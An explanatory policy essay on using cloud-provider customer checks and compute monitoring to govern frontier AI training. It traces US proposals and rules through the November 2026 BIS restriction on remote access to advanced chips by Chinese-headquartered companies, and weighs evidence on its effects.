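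| Code and data | Training data, model design, which evaluations the developer ran | Providers do not normally see it |

In 2024, pre-training a frontier model would have used tens of thousands of chips, running at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic. Serving a model to the public involves much more internet traffic. A provider could ask customers to declare what they are running, compare the declaration with an automated classification of the workload, and investigate when the classification is uncertain.

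It isn't clear how accurate this would be. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy from technical data about the machines, but telling training from inference is a different task. Researchers in this field also mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs would be more varied. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers trying to hide something would make the task harder.

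They rated the detection of large-scale pre-training and inference as "likely feasible", but did not say the same of post-training. This matters more now that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, uses more compute. Reinforcement learning combines inference with training, so its pattern is probably harder to recognise than that of pre-training.

A provider also can't tell what data a model learned from or whether its developer ran a particular safety evaluation. It could therefore help a regulator check whether a developer had crossed a compute threshold, but it couldn't help check compliance with most of the safety duties that follow.

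*Confidential computing* might eventually fill this gap. A protected area of the chip hides code and data from the provider but can also produce trustworthy evidence of what ran there. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model, that it had run an evaluation. NVIDIA's H100 has the necessary hardware, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested the technique for this purpose in commercial data centres.

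### Developers that own their data centres

Cloud providers and AI developers are not always independent of each other, though the argument so far assumes they are. Google and Meta run their own data centres. In 2024, OpenAI had close ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the most advanced AI research took place at or with such companies. Both partners gain from rapid progress, so they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

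Egan and Heim had left this problem for later research, though they thought large companies might have to keep the same records on their own use as on a customer's. *Governing Through the Cloud* goes further and would not let a company avoid the rules by calling its use internal. It suggests direct inspections, whistleblower schemes, licences for compute providers, and possibly antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

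These are reasonable suggestions, but most of them need a regulator or an employee to do the work that an independent cloud company would otherwise do. KYC checks would be least useful at the companies that train the largest models, which regulators already know about, and more useful for finding developers that regulators have not heard of.

Executive Order 14110 required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, and with fast enough internal connections, to report its existence and location to the government. That threshold is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s at top speed. Heim and colleagues noted that smaller clusters could train frontier models too. By their calculation, 60,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days (or about 57 days at the top speed used in the example above), and a cluster of that size would have been below the reporting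 threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed detailed rules in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rules about four months later.

### The proposed American rule

The US government wanted identity checks on cloud customers before the debate about frontier AI began. Hackers abroad were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of *Infrastructure as a Service* (IaaS), in which customers rent computing hardware remotely and run their own software on it. In 2023, Executive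 Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

BIS combined the two in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). Every US provider would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. It would then have to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same. Providers could choose their own methods if these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. BIS did not ask for national ID numbers because it thought collecting them would be too burdensome.

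A provider would also have to report a deal with a foreign customer if it knew the deal could let the customer train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Being aware that this was highly probable counted as knowing, so a provider could not protect itself by deliberately ignoring the signs. The Commerce Department would decide which models counted, and could use a compute threshold. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*, the proposal carried significant civil and criminal penalties.

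The rule was broader than what Egan and Heim had in mind, because its identity checks applied to foreign customers however little compute they used, even those on free trials, and covered services such as domain-name resolution that have little to do with AI. It was also narrower, because it did not require providers to verify American customers or report their training runs. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for all customers and thorough ones above a threshold. Heim and colleagues wanted the thorough checks to include American developers, since a dangerous model could come from one of them too. The government could also have compared providers' records with developers' own reports under Executive Order 14110.

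Many objections were about the rule's breadth. When the Commerce Department asked for early comments in 2021, some respondents supported identity checks and record-keeping. Others warned that compliance would be expensive, that skilled hackers would get around the checks, and that foreign customers might move to providers outside the US. Some asked how the rule would fit with European and Californian privacy law. The rule would also have covered small providers, which have less money for compliance than Microsoft or Amazon. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized cloud and web-hosting companies, responded to the 2024 proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

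Heim and colleagues did not defend the broad checks. They noted criticism that the checks would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems and make US providers less competitive. They argued that a scheme limited to frontier AI would avoid much of the burden because it would affect only a few large companies, and that privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation places fewer limits on data about companies than on data about people. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker because Egan and Heim's checks would collect the home addresses and ID numbers of people who own or run those companies. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the US, and Heim and colleagues expected similar trouble here. They suggested that, for customers based in allied countries, providers could report to the local government, which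 could then share some information with the US.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists Executive Order 13984 among the government's measures against foreign cyberattacks, so the department has a legal basis for the rule's identity checks if it wants to revive them. But the rule's duty to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which the same notice records as revoked.

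Export controls have since created a narrower reason to check customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Data-centre operators therefore have to find out where their larger customers are based and who owns them. The licence requirement depends on nationality and computing capacity, whether or not the customer is training a frontier model.

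## Can chip export controls work when chips can be rented remotely?

The November 2026 rule deals with a gap that Heim and his co-authors pointed out three years earlier. American export controls stopped Chinese companies from importing the best AI chips, but the companies could legally rent those chips in data centres outside China.

### What the controls restricted

On 7 October 2022, BIS introduced the first broad controls on exports to China. They required a licence for AI chips above certain performance limits, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. They also covered foreign products that depend on American technology, software or equipment, including the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for NVIDIA.

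BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. The original limits had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and NVIDIA had designed versions for China that stayed just below the threshold for that speed. The new rules closed this loophole. They also extended the chip controls to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and to Macau, with a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Exporters now needed a licence to ship controlled chips anywhere if the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, so a Chinese company could no longer get around the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

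The chip export controls did not apply to renting. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules do not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, described Chinese organisations getting around the controls both illegally and legally. Employees of SenseTime, a blacklisted facial-recognition company, said it had used intermediaries to smuggle in banned components. iFlyTek, a state-backed AI company blacklisted by the US over human rights abuses, legally rented controlled NVIDIA chips through the cloud. (The article first ran in Foreign Policy in June 2023 as *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*.)

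Against smuggling, they proposed random inspections. Sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS, and inspectors would check whether a sample of the registered owners still had theirs. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer, for less than $5 million. The arithmetic is plausible. If a share *s* of all chips has gone missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is:

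1 − (1 − s)^n

If about 2,300 of 5 million chips were missing, or one in 2,200, checking 5,000 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But a rented chip is still where its owner says it is, so an inspection wouldn't show who was using it.

### The case against a blanket ban

Some members of Congress wanted to ban cloud access altogether. Egan and Heim cite a July 2023 bill that would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Later that year, BIS asked the public how to handle cloud access. Heim and Egan (2023) advised against a blanket ban in their response, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*.

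Their main argument was that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, the US can't recall it or tell what it is doing, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster, so export controls on chips have to be blunt. A cloud company keeps the chip and can measure, limit or end each customer's use of it.

They also worried that Chinese users could turn to non-American cloud companies. Schneider and colleagues had raised the same possibility, and had written that the US had "no viable way" to control those services. A ban would then cost American companies business without denying China much compute. Heim and Egan added that a ban would give China another reason to develop its own chips, and that if the US acted alone, American providers might move their overseas data centres into foreign ownership.

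They wanted BIS to restrict particular organisations instead. Cloud companies would check the identity of any customer whose use passed 10^26 operations, and export rules would "effectively prevent" American providers from supplying that much to an organisation on the Entity List. Their paper two months earlier had suggested a licence requirement for the same purpose. Providers would also tell the government every six months how much compute they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts might mean that developers were splitting up large jobs, or renting chips for minor work to free their own for training.

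This plan would still have allowed Chinese companies to train strong models with much less than 10^26 operations. Companies not on the Entity List could also have used more than that, subject only to an identity check. Monitoring would have alerted the US that a rival was training a powerful model, but would not have stopped the rival from getting it.

Heim and Egan replied that restrictions could come later. They argued that the models of 2023 had not proved dangerous enough to justify strong limits, and that American developers would probably reach the next generation first. Executive Order 14110 required those developers to share their red-teaming results, so officials would learn of a serious new danger early and could quickly cut off Chinese customers. Customer checks would also reveal any Chinese organisation that was renting compute on a record scale.

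That is a reasonable case for waiting, but it depends on officials having the information. The order was revoked and the rule on identity checks is apparently unfinished, so the US ended up with neither the ban nor the monitoring. The reply also overstates how reversible cloud access is. A provider can cut off a customer during a training run, but after the run the customer has a finished model, and the US can't recall that any more than it can recall an exported chip.

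### What Chinese customers rented

In 2024, Reuters journalists found an early case of remote chip rental in Chinese procurement records. Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000, through an intermediary, for an Amazon Web Services account with access to A100 and H100 chips. The purchase broke no American rule. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assume for an H100, the money would have bought 5,600 chip-hours, or at most about 2 × 10^22 operations.

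That is one five-thousandth of Heim and Egan's threshold, so their scheme would have recorded the purchase only as part of a regional total. They would probably have accepted this, because they argued in their comment that a Chinese organisation using a small number of advanced chips gains little it could not already get at home.

By 2026 the deals were far larger. Tencent was reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centres for about $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). Neither company said which chips these were. If they performed like H100s running at 34% of top speed, they could carry out 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Under Heim and Egan's scheme, Oracle would have had to verify Tencent's identity, but it could have gone ahead unless Tencent was on the Entity List.

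ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a non-American supplier, the British company Nscale. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip, in a Norwegian data centre that Nscale runs (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

Heim and his co-authors had expected a ban to send customers to companies like Nscale, but ByteDance went to Nscale without one. Because Nscale depends on NVIDIA for its chips, the US could influence how it uses them. Schneider and colleagues had themselves written that if Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad refused to cooperate on customer checks, the US could place end-use controls on exported chips to stop those companies from offering them. This weakens their claim that foreign cloud services were beyond American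 control.

### How the law changed in 2026

In January 2026, BIS added checks on remote users to its licensing rules for exporting certain advanced chips to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, required the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. Applicants also had to give BIS a list of remote end users with locations or parent companies in China, Russia and six other places.

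In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that Heim analysed at RAND. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left some doubt about older requirements. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, wherever it was. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement had been in force since November 2023. The guidance covered only chips sent to subsidiaries, so a subsidiary in Malaysia could still rent them from a neighbouring data centre.

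The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addressed renting. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS uses its power over chip exports to control what foreign data centres do with the chips. A data centre that bought its chips legally also needs a licence if it later takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or risk losing access to future exports. BIS will decide applications case by case.

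The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), either at one data centre or across several linked ones, as Morrison Foerster explain. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

At 34% of top speed, 760 H100s would need about twelve years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than Heim and Egan had in mind. By the same calculation, ByteDance's B200s in Norway would reach about six times the threshold, while a single customer the size of Shenzhen University would probably stay well below it.

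| | Heim and Egan's 2023 proposal | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted customers | Organisations on the Entity List | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations in total | 12 million TPP of computing capacity |
| Who has to comply | American cloud companies | Chip exporters and overseas data centres, including foreign-owned ones |
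| Customer checks | Identity, key staff and beneficial owners of every customer above the threshold | Direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries |
| Exemption by use | None | Commercial recommender systems |

Which customers a rule covers matters as much as its threshold. An Entity List rule works only if officials keep the list up to date. Schneider and colleagues cited US officials who said that the Russian and Chinese militaries could set up a shell company in "mere days", while discovering the smuggling could take years. Listing a firm can also be delayed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes reports that the Commerce Department waited months before listing Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, in November 2026. A rule based on where customers are headquartered needs no separate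 decision about each company, but data centres still have to work out who owns a customer, and a well-hidden shell company could deceive them too.

The exemption for recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, creates another difficulty. Tencent and ByteDance both run large recommender systems. A data centre operator may have to decide whether a customer is training a recommender system or a frontier model. Heim's work on cloud monitoring gives little reason to think the operator could tell reliably without seeing the customer's code or data.

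The rule is narrower than the blanket ban that Heim and Egan opposed, because it has a threshold and allows licences. It resembles the end-use controls that Schneider and colleagues had suggested as a fallback, but it covers every overseas data centre, not only Chinese-run ones. The resemblance doesn't show that their suggestion influenced the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security.

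BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if the necessary reports are filed. BIS describes the remote-access rule as covering overseas data centres, so it appears to leave Chinese customers free to rent chips inside the US, where Heim and Egan thought the government could watch them best. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would go further by extending export-control law to remote access itself.

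### Would strict limits preserve the American lead?

In a December 2026 report, Rhodium Group compares two possible policies by estimating how much more compute the US would have than Chinese companies. Under the first, Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. The American advantage falls from a peak of seven times in 2027 to five times in 2030, or three times if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under the second, the US strictly enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for chip sales to China. The advantage in 2030 is then 17 times if China's chip production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows quickly.

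Strict controls therefore preserve a larger lead for any given level of Chinese chip production, which supports the objection to monitored access. But Heim and Egan feared that a ban would encourage China to make more chips. If strict controls turned slow growth into fast growth, the US would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, so the controls would have gained nothing. Beijing is already trying to become self-sufficient, so the result depends on how much faster Chinese factories would expand because of the controls. Rhodium's strict scenario also restricts much more than remote access, so a remote access rule alone would have a smaller effect.

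### The effect on Chinese developers

There is little evidence about the rule's effects, since it had been in force for only about two weeks by early December 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months or so to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. That forecast is for a complete cut-off, whereas the rule still allows licences and smaller rentals.

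Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation from their models. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with two to three trillion.
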